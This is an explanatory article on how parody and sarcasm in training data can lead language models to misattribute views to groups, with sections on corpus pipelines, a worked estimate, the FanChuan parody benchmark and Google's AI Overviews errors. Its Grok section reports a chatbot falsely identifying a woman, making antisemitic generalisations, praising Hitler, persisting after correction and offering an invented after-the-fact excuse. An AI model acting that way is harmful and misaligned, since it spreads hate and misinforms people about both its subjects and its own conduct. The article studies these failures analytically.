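# How parody and sarcasm in training text affect what language models learn about people's views

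## How a parody can pass for a sincere opinion in training text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text from a very large collection of human writing. Some of the writers imitated opponents to mock them, or wrote the opposite of what they thought, and often nothing on the page shows this. If training treats those passages like any others, the model may credit a group or an author with views they do not hold, or hold less often than its output implies. Avoiding this error, called misattribution, requires some ability to recognize stance, which is whether a writer actually supports a claim, opposes it or is neutral.

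### What training keeps and what it drops

The basic training task for a language model is next-token prediction. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Training compares the prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable next time. Suppose a document begins "As a cyclist, I think red lights are" and the next word is "optional". Training makes "optional" more probable after that opening, whether the writer was a reckless cyclist or a motorist parodying one.

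Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this exercise over trillions of tokens. Most developers keep their data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages. Finetuning comes later and trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Developers call this stage post-training, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that it adjusts an assistant character's answers towards what the developer prefers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. That small share can still have a large effect on how an assistant answers, but most of what a model learns about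 how cyclists, Catholics or economists talk presumably comes from pretraining.

A person who opens a web page sees a site name, a byline, perhaps a comment section full of people laughing. Much of that disappears on the way into the training data. The Olmo 3 pipeline extracts the text from each page and then deletes long strings that recur across the collection, such as headers and footers, keeping at least one copy of each. A standing notice that a site publishes satire could easily go the same way, surviving once in the corpus and vanishing from the articles it applied to. (That is an inference; Ettinger and colleagues do not report on such notices.)

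The loss is better documented for social media. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, drew on 378 million Reddit posts and tested three layouts: whole threads as single documents, partial threads, and every post or comment on its own. Small test models scored best when each comment stood alone, so Dolma used that layout. The paper suggests that the artificial formatting of the joined threads may have lowered the scores. With comments separated, a sarcastic reply entered the corpus without the post it answered or the next person's "you're joking, right?". The scores measured general ability, and a model could do well on them without correctly identifying what any commenter really thought. Dolma also lost bylines because it removed recurring paragraphs, including the author's line under every article by the same person.

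Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) illustrate the general problem in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* with two documents about the Apple executive Tim Cook, a biography and a meme about how Tim no longer cooks. People adjust for the source, but the researchers write that language models "process all content as equivalent samples".

### Parody, sarcasm and satire

Everyday speech runs these three together, and they produce different mistakes.

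Parody imitates a speaker or a position, usually with exaggeration, to mock it. For example, someone mocking cyclists might write, "As a cyclist, I believe red lights are a form of oppression, and the pedestrian I clipped this morning should thank me for the exercise." This is first-person parody, because the writer pretends to hold the mocked view. Taken literally, it misrepresents what the author believes and, worse, gives false evidence of what cyclists think.

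A sarcastic writer says something other than what they mean, often the opposite, usually to criticise. For example, a driver stuck beside an empty cycle lane might write, "Wonderful, another bike lane. My commute was getting far too short." A reader who took this literally would wrongly conclude that the driver welcomes the lane, but would not attribute any opinion to cyclists.

Satire is the broader category. It criticises people or institutions through humour, and it may use parody or sarcasm to do so. A mock news story headlined "Council Closes Hospital To Make Room For Bike Lane" satirises the council, but a reader who takes it literally will believe the closure happened. The dictionary definitions in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) draw a similar distinction. They define satire by its purpose, which is to expose and criticise, and parody by its exaggerated imitation of a style.

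First-person parody is the main concern when a model could attribute mock views to a group that doesn't hold them, because it names the group and is written as if a member were speaking.

### Three places where the error can occur

A model can misread a text in its prompt. For example, someone might paste in the red-lights post, ask what the writer believes, and get the wrong answer. This is the easiest failure to test because the tester has both the text and the correct reading.

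A model can also learn a false association from parody in its training text. If it trained on many parody posts in which a self-described cyclist scorns red lights, its answers about what cyclists think may lean that way, even when the question contains no parody. To prove that parody was the cause, a researcher would have to compare models trained with and without it, since sincere posts, hostile stereotypes and news coverage could all produce the same answers.

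Finally, a model can repeat a false attribution in an answer. The model may have misread the parody itself, or it may be relying on a person who did. For example, a journalist might report a parody account's posts as a real cyclist's opinions, and a chatbot with web search might then repeat the report. The chatbot has read the report correctly, but the report is wrong, so better recognition of parody would not help unless the chatbot also checked the original posts.

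An AI assistant can misread a parody it looks up while answering a question, which is different from learning from parody in training. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union organised, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how four AI assistants answer questions about the news. Radio France asked about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute at Donald Trump's inauguration. According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, Google's Gemini replied that Musk had "an erection in his right arm", apparently after taking a comedian's satirical column at face value. Press Gazette adds that Gemini cited a satirical Radio France segment as its source but linked to a YouTube video from The Telegraph. The citation suggests that Gemini looked up the segment in order to answer. If so, the incident isn't evidence of how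 parody affects pretraining. It also concerned an event rather than anyone's opinions.

### People make the same mistake

The internet adage known as Poe's law comes from a post Nathan Poe made on 10 August 2005 in the Christian Forums thread "Big contradictions in the evolution theory". "Without a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor", he wrote, it is impossible to parody a creationist without someone mistaking the parody for the real thing. Wiktionary's *Poe's law* preserves the post. Another user had just remarked on how useful the winking smiley was, and Know Your Meme's *Poe's Law* traces similar advice to more than two decades earlier. The adage is a quip, not a measurement, and quite a weak claim, since it requires only that *someone* be fooled.

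*The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) examined how viewers interpreted Stephen Colbert, the American comedian who played a blustering conservative pundit on *The Colbert Report*. The researchers showed 332 undergraduates a three-minute clip in which Colbert, in character, interviews the liberal radio host Amy Goodman and tells her that conservatives are right and liberals wrong. The students placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and answered three questions about whether Colbert meant what he said. The researchers combined those three answers into one score.

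More conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert only pretended to be joking. Each step towards the conservative end of the scale was associated with a rise of 0.377 in the combined score (standard error 0.077, p < .001), after controlling for sex, race, age, income, party and how often the student watched the show. Conservative students were also more likely to see Colbert as conservative and as disliking liberals. They tended to see him as a Republican too, but that difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .06). Students' ideology was not significantly related to whether they found him funny (coefficient 0.017).

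In a radio interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre said conservative viewers understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative but thought his real target was liberal thinking. She rejected the conclusion, common in the press, that they had missed the joke. So a reader can recognise a text as comedy and still get the author's stance backwards. This matters for language models because correctly labelling a passage "satire" does not establish what its author believes.

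These students could see Colbert's face and hear his voice, and about 95% of them watched the show at least sometimes. The more often they watched, the less they took him at his word. But LaMarre and colleagues argue that the students lacked a cue from Colbert himself, who almost never broke character, whereas his fellow satirist Jon Stewart would laugh and comment as himself. The study used one clip and communication students from one university, so it is weak evidence about human readers in general, and its coefficients do not apply to software. The researchers left for future work the question of whether people who remember a line but forget who said it might also forget that it was a joke. Text extraction creates a similar problem when it deliberately keeps the main text of a web page and discards the rest, which can include the name of the source.

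### How far off a literal reader would be

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. No one seems to have published measurements of the real numbers for any group.

Take all the texts written in a group's voice, say every post that speaks as a cyclist. A share *q* of them is parody. Sincere posts voice some extreme claim (cyclists should ignore red lights) at a rate *s*, and parodies voice it at a rate *p*. A reader who takes everything literally will estimate that the group voices the claim at the rate

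(1 − q)s + qp.

With q = 0.10, s = 0.05 and p = 0.90, the sincere posts contribute 0.045 and the parodies 0.09, so the estimate is 13.5%, against a true rate of 5%. Parody makes up a tenth of the posts but two thirds of those that voice the extreme claim, because parodists exaggerate. Subtracting s from the formula gives the error, q(p − s), which is 8.5 percentage points here. The error is zero if parodists and sincere members voice a claim equally often, but even rare parody can distort the estimate substantially if it concentrates on a claim that sincere members seldom make.

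Now let the reader get better at spotting jokes. Suppose it recognises and discards a share *r* of the parodies and loses no sincere text. The estimate becomes

[(1 − q)s + (1 − r)qp] / (1 − rq),

where the denominator shrinks because there are fewer posts left to count. With r = 0.40 this is 0.099 / 0.96, or about 10.3%, still double the truth. At 80% recognition it is 6.8%. To come within one percentage point of the right answer the reader would have to catch about 89% of the parodies. The assumption that no sincere text is lost is generous, too, since the sincere posts most likely to look like parody are the extreme ones.

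The "true" 5% is the rate among sincere posts, and people who post are not a fair sample of people who cycle. More importantly, pretraining trains a model to predict how often text with this sort of opening continues in this sort of way, and 13.5% is the correct frequency. It is an error only when someone treats it as a fact about cyclists.

### Reasons to expect less harm, and their limits

There is a reasonable argument that a language model will do better than this literal reader. Parody tends to escalate, and its context differs from that of sincere writing. The replies joke along, regular visitors recognise the site's name, and other pages comment on it. A model that separates parodists from true believers can predict all of this more accurately. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it should favour the distinction even though nobody labels the data. Marks and colleagues argue more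 generally that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires modelling the goals and dispositions of the people in it.

Andreas built a toy version of this argument. He invented an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He then trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without indicating who had written what. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. Andreas also cites an earlier experiment on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit inside a network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, though the training data included no star ratings. There are signs of something similar for humour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*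 (2025) reports an internal feature that responds most strongly, in pretraining text, to descriptions of satirical and sarcastic speech.

Every author in the toy encyclopedia writes what he believes, so it contains no parody. A fourth type of author might copy the first type's propositions without believing them. The network could learn to tell the two types apart if the impostor exaggerates, but if his copy is perfect, no amount of training on the text will separate them.

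Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give this point a general form. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the words, and C the context, which includes who is speaking. Then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about meaning that remains once the words are known. The first term on the right is the part that would remain even if the context were known too, and the second is the part that context would clear up. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the left-hand side limits how often *any* system working from the words alone can recover the meaning, even a perfect learner with infinite data. Suppose, in the cyclist example, that every extreme post used the same sentence. The best guess would be "parody" every time, and it would be wrong for the one post in three that was sincere. Real documents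 are longer than a sentence and contain some of their own context, so the practical limit is looser. They tested their bounds on artificial languages, omitted pronouns in Mandarin and descriptions of colours, but these tests don't show how tight the limit is for parody.

If missing context is the problem, labelling documents with their source might help. Gao and colleagues placed each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) then matched the average test score of an ordinary one while using 33% less data. The source evidently carries information that is hard to work out from the text. Other labels may not have the same effect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and labels for topic or format made no noticeable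 difference. Labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars and found that models trained with such labels became worse at inferring hidden properties from a short prompt. None of these experiments tested parody, but by analogy, a model that had always seen satirical sites under their own names might cope less well with a joke that arrives without one.

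The FanChuan benchmark of parody comments attempts to measure how often models recognise parody. The optimistic argument also requires models to discount what they recognise, and there is some evidence that they can do one without the other. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated the reliability of sources moderately well (a correlation of 0.41 with outside ratings), but a claim from a reliable source shifted them hardly any further than one from an unreliable source. That experiment supplied its claims in the prompt. Experiments with documents marked as false address the separate question of whether a warning attached to a document changes what a model absorbs in training.

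Even if a model had learned to tell every parodist from every believer, a request to continue a post beginning "As a cyclist, I think" would be ambiguous, because either could have written those words. Andreas's network, when sampled without any instruction, produced its three kinds of author in roughly the proportions of its training data. A pretrained model that did the same would be back at 13.5%, even though it could tell who was joking.

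## Grok and the invented activist, July 2025

In July 2025 the chatbot Grok mistook an apparently fake social media account for a sincere left-wing activist, and then used her surname to make claims about Jews. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and replies in public on his social network, X. Anyone there can tag it under a post with a question such as "is this real?", and the bot often answers with a short post of its own, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

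### What happened

Flash floods in Texas on 4 July killed many people, including children at a Christian summer camp. An X account named Cindy Steinberg (@Rad_Reflections) celebrated the deaths of white children and called them future fascists. The Blaze quoted some of its posts, and the account has since disappeared.

On the morning of 8 July, another user posted a still from a TikTok video unrelated to the floods, in which a young woman responded to a sexist comment about women in the military. Someone asked Grok who she was. According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg, gave the @Rad_Reflections handle, and accused her of celebrating the children's deaths. It added "every damn time" about the surname, a phrase antisemites use to point out Jewish names.

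Grok misidentified the woman. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that what appears to be the same video was on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods. According to Israel National News, NBC News ran a reverse image search and found that the woman's nametag read "Nielsen".

Users asked what the surname remark meant, and Grok answered that people with names like Steinberg often turn up in extreme left-wing activism, "not every time, but enough to raise eyebrows". When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Other users then tried to provoke similar replies.

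Several users told Grok that it had misidentified the woman. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged the mistake more than once but kept citing Steinberg and posting antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation. At around 6 p.m. Eastern time, Grok described its praise of Hitler as an error by an earlier version of the model. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* quotes another reply, which called the Hitler post "a sarcastic jab at a troll". There is no reason to believe that explanation, because a chatbot that produces an excuse after the fact is not reporting an earlier intention.

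### Who ran the account

No journalist seems to have named the person behind the account. The New York Times' *Musk's chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That's not the worst part* (2025) calls it a fake that existed to provoke outrage. Czopek credits Rolling Stone with the description "troll account", while The Daily Dot's *Grok went on racist rampage across X* (2025) calls it only "likely fake". The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No*, gave specific reasons: the account used stolen and AI-generated photos, and its short history consisted entirely of trolling.

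Grok later generated text blaming a "groyper troll hoax" (groypers are a far-right online movement), but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who ran the account. *Operation My Fellow Jews* (Fagan, 2021) documents a precedent from 2019, when users of the message board 4chan created dozens of fake Twitter accounts under stereotypically Jewish names, many of them posing as rabbis, and posted inflammatory material. Someone may have copied the tactic in 2025, but nothing published connects the two.

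The case that Steinberg was invented is fairly strong, but the operator's politics and purpose remain guesswork. It's also debatable whether the account was a parody, which usually means at least some readers are supposed to see the joke, or a hoax meant to fool everyone. Either way, a reader who takes text literally sees a first-person statement of a view that the writer probably doesn't hold.

### A fake speaker, then a whole group

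Grok made two mistakes about stance: it treated the posts as sincere, and it treated one supposed activist as typical of Jews. Correcting the first would not have corrected the second, because even a real Cindy Steinberg who meant every word would have been only one person. The posts about the floods that The Blaze quotes don't mention being Jewish, and Grok linked them to Jews through the surname Steinberg.

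Grok's use of the stereotype did not depend on the fake account. The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* reports that Grok was already blaming Jewish executives for "forced diversity" in Hollywood on 6 July, two days before the exchange about the video. The Steinberg account gave Grok an example for a claim it was already making. The corrections may have achieved so little because they removed the example but left the claim in place. Piper complained that people have the same habit when they learn that they fell for a troll and decide that somebody like that probably exists.

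Grok was also inconsistent, and it's hard to find a settled opinion about Jews in one of its replies to the Steinberg account. In that reply, which Israel National News quotes, Grok made jokes about Jewish food and the Sabbath, then added that such hatred "transcends tribe".

### xAI's explanation and its rivals

xAI blamed the incident on Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's developer writes and the model receives before the user's message. In its statement of 12 July, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, the company wrote that a software update had added outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the public bot off. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

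xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and identified three lines as the culprits. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI concluded, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The statement gives no results from the experiments.

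Some of the other outdated instructions could explain parts of the Steinberg exchange, although xAI did not blame them. They required Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post, which may be why a question about a woman's identity produced an answer about the floods. They also barred links and citations, so readers could not see the basis for the identification. Another instruction required Grok to make clear when it was guessing, but it did not do so in this exchange.

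xAI blamed an update made on the night of 7 July, which cannot explain what Grok posted on 6 July. But xAI had also rewritten Grok's regular system prompt that weekend. The new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Wyatt Walls, an X user whom Mowshowitz quotes, said xAI had deleted lines urging caution about X posts and web search results. If he was right, Grok was operating under instructions to distrust the media, and without its earlier warning about X posts, when it responded to the Steinberg account.

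xAI later changed this. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised prompt that told Grok to treat the viewpoints of X users as biased too. That is sensible but slightly beside the point, since a biased person still means what they say. A warning about bias doesn't prompt the model to ask whether the speaker is sincere, or exists.

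A few sentences of instruction can shift what Grok tells people about political groups. Before the July changes, Grok had answered that right-wing political violence in America since 2016 was more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents when the New York Times tested it after the change of 6 July.

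Mowshowitz, however, was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he presumed that xAI had also finetuned the model. But he wrote this on 9 July, before xAI disclosed the outdated instructions, which were much more provocative than that line.

Musk's comments seem at odds with his company's. On the day of the apology he posted that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. In June he had asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and Czopek found that the replies included many falsehoods. It is not publicly known whether any of them reached the training data. In *Will the real MechaHitler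 please stand up?*, Read suspects that the prompt and new training data both contributed, and adds that Grok may have been imitating Musk.

These explanations are compatible up to a point. Instructions can only bring out what a model is able to produce, so the prompt could have triggered the replies while training supplied the material. The best evidence that the prompt was the trigger is that the problem seems to have been limited to the public account. xAI wrote that the incident affected none of its other services, and Mowshowitz, relying on users' reports, also thought the private version of Grok had behaved normally. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a stray update, but the outside reports support its account on this point.

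### Why live posts are poor evidence about pretraining

Grok cannot have learned about Cindy Steinberg in pretraining. The floods were four days old when it named her, and developers collect pretraining text well before they release a model. The name must have come from live retrieval, in which software searches for posts or web pages and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Training has lasting effects because it changes the model's internal numbers. Retrieval leaves those numbers unchanged, so without the posts in its prompt, the model would have no information about Steinberg.

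The speed of the recovery also suggests that pretraining alone did not cause the problem. On Wednesday morning The Forward asked Grok again which 20th-century leader would be best, and it suggested Nelson Mandela. xAI could not have repeated pretraining overnight. But it had removed instructions and added a block on hate speech, and the new question was asked outside the original hostile thread, so one changed answer isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference.

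The surname stereotype is a harder case. The catchphrase is older than the incident and Grok could explain it fluently, so pretraining probably taught the model what it means, but that doesn't show that pretraining taught it the stereotype is true. Even if pretraining did leave the model inclined to believe the stereotype, the source could have been sincere antisemitism, which is common online. Nothing in the incident points to parody. Comparing models trained with and without parody, with retrieval switched off, could show whether parody was responsible, but outsiders can't do that with Grok because xAI discloses so little about its training data.

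Screenshots are also weak evidence about training because, as Mowshowitz points out, messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a shocking reply may have had a prompt that nobody else saw. Grok's remarks about its own workings, such as its claim that Musk had "dialed down the woke filters", are no better as evidence, because a model's output is not a reliable record of what its developers changed.

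### Other jokes that chatbots took literally

Google ran into a simpler version of the problem in 2024 with AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, the system recommended one to three a day, according to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, which traced the idea to The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. Google explained in its own account, *AI Overviews*, that hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, and that a geological software provider had republished the satire on its website. The summary linked to that website. A reader who would recognise the joke in The Onion might be less sure of it on a geology company's site.

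Google also admitted that some summaries had used "sarcastic or troll-y" posts from discussion forums. Users traced the advice to put glue in pizza to an 11-year-old Reddit post, according to Lifehacker. These errors were about food, though the rocks joke comes close to misattribution. The Onion's article credits the recommendation to geologists, so a summary that repeated the credit would attribute to them a view they don't hold, though it would be unlikely to hurt their reputation.

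The Steinberg exchange is the only one of these cases, including the Radio France one from the EBU study, in which a model turned an apparently insincere post into a claim about what members of a real group tend to think.

Systems that rely entirely on social media are especially prone to this sort of mistake. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok Will Get All Its News From X* reports that Musk said Grok's news summaries on X would draw only on posts there, not on news articles. If enough users share the same joke, such a system has no outside report to check it against.

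The July incident itself soon turned up in Grok's web searches. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, and users found that it sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler", a video game character's name that the earlier Grok had used for itself. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the viral meme. The joke was about a day old when Grok 4 was released, so it is very unlikely to have been in the model's pretraining data. xAI then changed the prompt again, telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier Groks.

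## Parody comments in the FanChuan benchmark

The Steinberg posts came from one fake speaker. Testing how well models handle this kind of text in general requires many labeled examples. In *FanChuan*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 21,210 social media comments by 14,755 users and marked which ones were parody. The benchmark's name comes from a Chinese internet term for parody. The paper defines the term as imitating a role or position opposite to one's own, which is close to first-person parody.

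One of the paper's examples is an argument about whether a man should hand over his salary to his girlfriend. Two commenters say yes, because it shows trust and because women manage household money better. A third says men need money of their own. A fourth urges "sisters" never to marry a man who won't share his earnings or who makes less than a million a year. The fifth praises a finance executive who hands over his salary and makes breakfast at 5 a.m. The last two commenters actually oppose the idea and are writing parody. A literal reader would count four people in favour and one against, but two are in favour and three are against.

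### Seven online arguments

Zheng and colleagues looked for posts that had started heated debates, sampled the comments under each, and kept a post if more than 3% of the sample was parody. This produced seven datasets. The four Chinese ones concern a vocational-school student's surprising result in a mathematics competition (Alibaba-Math), payments to a bride's family (BridePrice), a video creator's elaborate scheme to make people drink more water (DrinkWater), and a Counter-Strike 2 final (CS2). The three English ones come from a university forum (CampusLife), comments on a video debate with Trump supporters (Tiktok-Trump), and Reddit discussions of Trump (Reddit-Trump).

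Of the comments, 1,239 (5.8%) are parody. This percentage isn't an estimate of how common parody is online, because the researchers left out posts with little of it.

Even a small share of parodies can outnumber the sincere comments on one side. Of the 1,774 comments in BridePrice, annotators labeled 20 as supportive, 385 as opposed and 84 as parody. The paper describes opponents of the custom posing as its supporters. It doesn't report which side each parody pretends to take, but if all 84 pretend to support the custom, and the labels match the writers' actual views, someone who read every comment literally would count 104 supportive comments instead of 20.

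Native speakers of each language read up on the controversy, then labelled each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a statement, and then as parody or not. Three people voted on each comment, and if they reached no consensus, the annotator who knew the topic best decided. An experienced annotator then rechecked every comment marked as parody, plus any that language models had flagged as parody and the humans had not. This recheck could slightly inflate the models' scores, because it could add parodies that a model had spotted but not those that both the models and the humans had missed.

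The paper's own authors labeled the comments. They report no agreement rate and did not ask the commenters what they had meant. The labels are therefore informed interpretations, and some depend on very local knowledge. For example, one DrinkWater comment repeatedly praises the video creator's "idea". All four models in a case study correctly classified it as parody, but none identified the pun, which is that the Chinese word sounds like "dog shit".

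FanChuan's parody category is fairly broad. Some of the English examples are plain sarcasm, such as congratulating the losing debater on her "solid points", and the Reddit parodists imitate one man's way of talking. BridePrice most closely matches the misattribution problem, because its parodists write as women who demand rich husbands.

The benchmark sets three tasks: detect the parodies, classify the stance of each comment, and classify the stance of each user. (The paper calls the last two "sentiment", but the annotators answered a question about stance.)

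### Scores against a detector that calls everything parody

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here because a model that labeled every Reddit-Trump comment as not parody would classify 88% of them correctly. Zheng and colleagues instead use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that are parody) and recall (the share of parodies that the model flags). A model that flags nothing would have an F1 score of zero.

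A model can still earn a respectable-looking F1 without any skill by calling every comment parody. Its recall is then 100% and its precision equals the share of parody in the data, π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

On Reddit-Trump, 171 of 1,388 comments are parody, so π = 12.3% and the baseline F1 is about 22%. The paper does not report this baseline. The table's figures are based on counts for each whole dataset, so the true baseline for the 30% of comments used in testing may differ a little. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, received no training examples. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, was finetuned on labelled comments.

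| Dataset | Parodies / comments | Always-parody F1 (%) | GPT-4o F1 (%) | Finetuned Gemma-2-9B F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-Math | 489 / 8,353 | 11.1 | 15.9 | 20.2 |
| BridePrice | 84 / 1,774 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 55.6 |
| DrinkWater | 113 / 3,659 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 16.8 |
| CS2 | 196 / 3,196 | 11.6 | 18.9 | 29.1 |
| CampusLife | 89 / 1,206 | 13.7 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Tiktok-Trump | 97 / 1,634 | 11.2 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
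| Reddit-Trump | 171 / 1,388 | 21.9 | 37.3 | 47.4 |

GPT-4o beat the baseline on every dataset, by 15 to 28 points on the English datasets but only 3 to 7 on the Chinese ones. On BridePrice, the dataset that matters most here, it did little better than a program that labels every comment as parody.

An F1 score does not show which mistakes a model makes. GPT-4o's 37% on Reddit-Trump could mean that it caught 23% of the parodies and flagged no sincere comments, or that it caught every parody and wrongly flagged more than three sincere comments for each one. The cyclist calculation depends on recall, which the paper does not report, so these scores can't be used in it.

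The case study contains both kinds of mistake. One BridePrice comment, labeled parody, tells a "sis" to drop a boyfriend who won't hand over his salary card, since there are plenty of good men. All four models took it as sincere. Claude 3.5 explained that its tone and opinions were "consistent with the real thoughts of a specific group". If the label is right, that explanation misattributes the parody's views to a real group. But the comment is fairly mild, and a sincere person could easily have written it. The annotators said they labeled it parody because the writer used "sister" to imitate a woman and rejected men completely. Three of the four models made the opposite mistake with a furious but sincere attack on two Counter-Strike players, calling it parody largely because it was so extreme.

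Earlier researchers had reported much higher scores on an easier problem. Maronikolakis, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Political Parody in Social Media*, gathered 131,666 tweets from 184 accounts belonging to politicians and their parodists, and reached an F1 of 89.7%. Ao, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Humor and Sarcasm for Improving Political Parody Detection*, raised this to 91.2% on the same data. About half of those tweets are parody, so labeling every tweet as parody would score 67%. The tweets were also labeled by account, so everything a parodist posted counted as parody. Ao and colleagues' classifier got one such tweet wrong that reads, in full, "I fully support the Digital Singles Market." The only sign of a joke is the extra "s" in "Singles", because the European Union policy is called the Digital Single Market.

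### What finetuning taught the model

After finetuning, Gemma-2-9B had the best score of any method on five of the seven datasets, and its BridePrice score was four times GPT-4o's. But the BridePrice test set contains only about 25 parodies, so a few comments could change the score a lot. DeepSeek-R1-7B, another small model, scored below the always-parody baseline on four datasets even after finetuning.

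Gemma's skill at detecting parody transferred poorly between datasets. In a separate experiment, a copy trained on BridePrice scored 60% on that dataset, 8% on Reddit-Trump and zero on Tiktok-Trump. It fell below the always-parody baseline on five of the other six datasets. Copies trained on one of the Trump datasets did reasonably well on the other, at about 39%. Gemma seems to have mostly learned how people joke about a particular subject. A developer who wanted to find parody across a whole pretraining corpus could not label examples for every subject in it.

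### Stance is harder to read in parody

The stance task matters more for misattribution than the detection task does. Zheng and colleagues scored it with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible stance. GPT-4o's average fell from 42.3% on ordinary comments to 26.8% on parody, and Claude 3.5's fell from 39.0% to 24.9%. Three much simpler classifiers, trained on part of the data, dropped only 5.5 to 7.1 points and scored higher on parody than all the large models.

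The paper suggests that the large models had not seen these recent controversies in training, whereas the simple classifiers had. That is plausible, but part of the drop may come from using macro-F1, which gives each stance equal weight. If very few parodists hold a particular stance, a few errors on their comments can lower the whole score considerably. The paper doesn't break down the errors, so it is unclear how often a model reversed the writer's stance and how often it predicted "neutral". On CampusLife, GPT-4o did slightly better on parody than on other comments.

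### What the surrounding conversation adds

The prompt used for GPT-4o's scores in the table contained only the comment, without the topic, whereas the annotators had seen the discussion. The comparison with human readers is therefore unfair, but the prompt resembles the training data in Dolma, where each Reddit comment appeared on its own.

GPT-4o's average F1 rose from 24.0% to 28.5% when the researchers added background on the topic and, where available, the comment being answered. Its score rose on six datasets, including from 37.3% to 45.2% on Reddit-Trump, but fell from 39.5% to 34.5% on Tiktok-Trump. Claude 3.5's average score barely changed, and Qwen2.5 got worse.

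Context made a much larger difference in a newer test. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about indirect and mocking comments on Chinese social media, with five possible readings of each comment. Eight models averaged 68.7% with the preceding conversation and 29.6% without it, where guessing would give 20%. The drop is this large partly because the researchers kept only comments that depend on context. Surprisingly, the original post mattered more than the comment directly above. In tests on three of the models, removing the post lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points, while removing the comment directly above lowered it by only about 1 point.

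An author's other posts can also help. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026), Sucu, Zhou and colleagues gave seven models summaries of forum users' earlier posts. Well-chosen political posts worked better than a larger random selection.

Researchers who use models to measure public opinion face the same difficulty. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used a language model's labels to measure stance in Reddit comments about the Israel-Gaza war, and it lists sarcasm and missing thread context among its limitations.

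### Do newer models do better?

Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worse at detecting parody. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18.4% over six datasets, against 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. They speculate that logical analysis interferes with picking up tone. The abstract mentions "GPT-o3", but the experiments used o3-mini, a smaller model. The paper was first posted in February 2025, so all its models are old, and the result may not hold for the reasoning models of late 2026.

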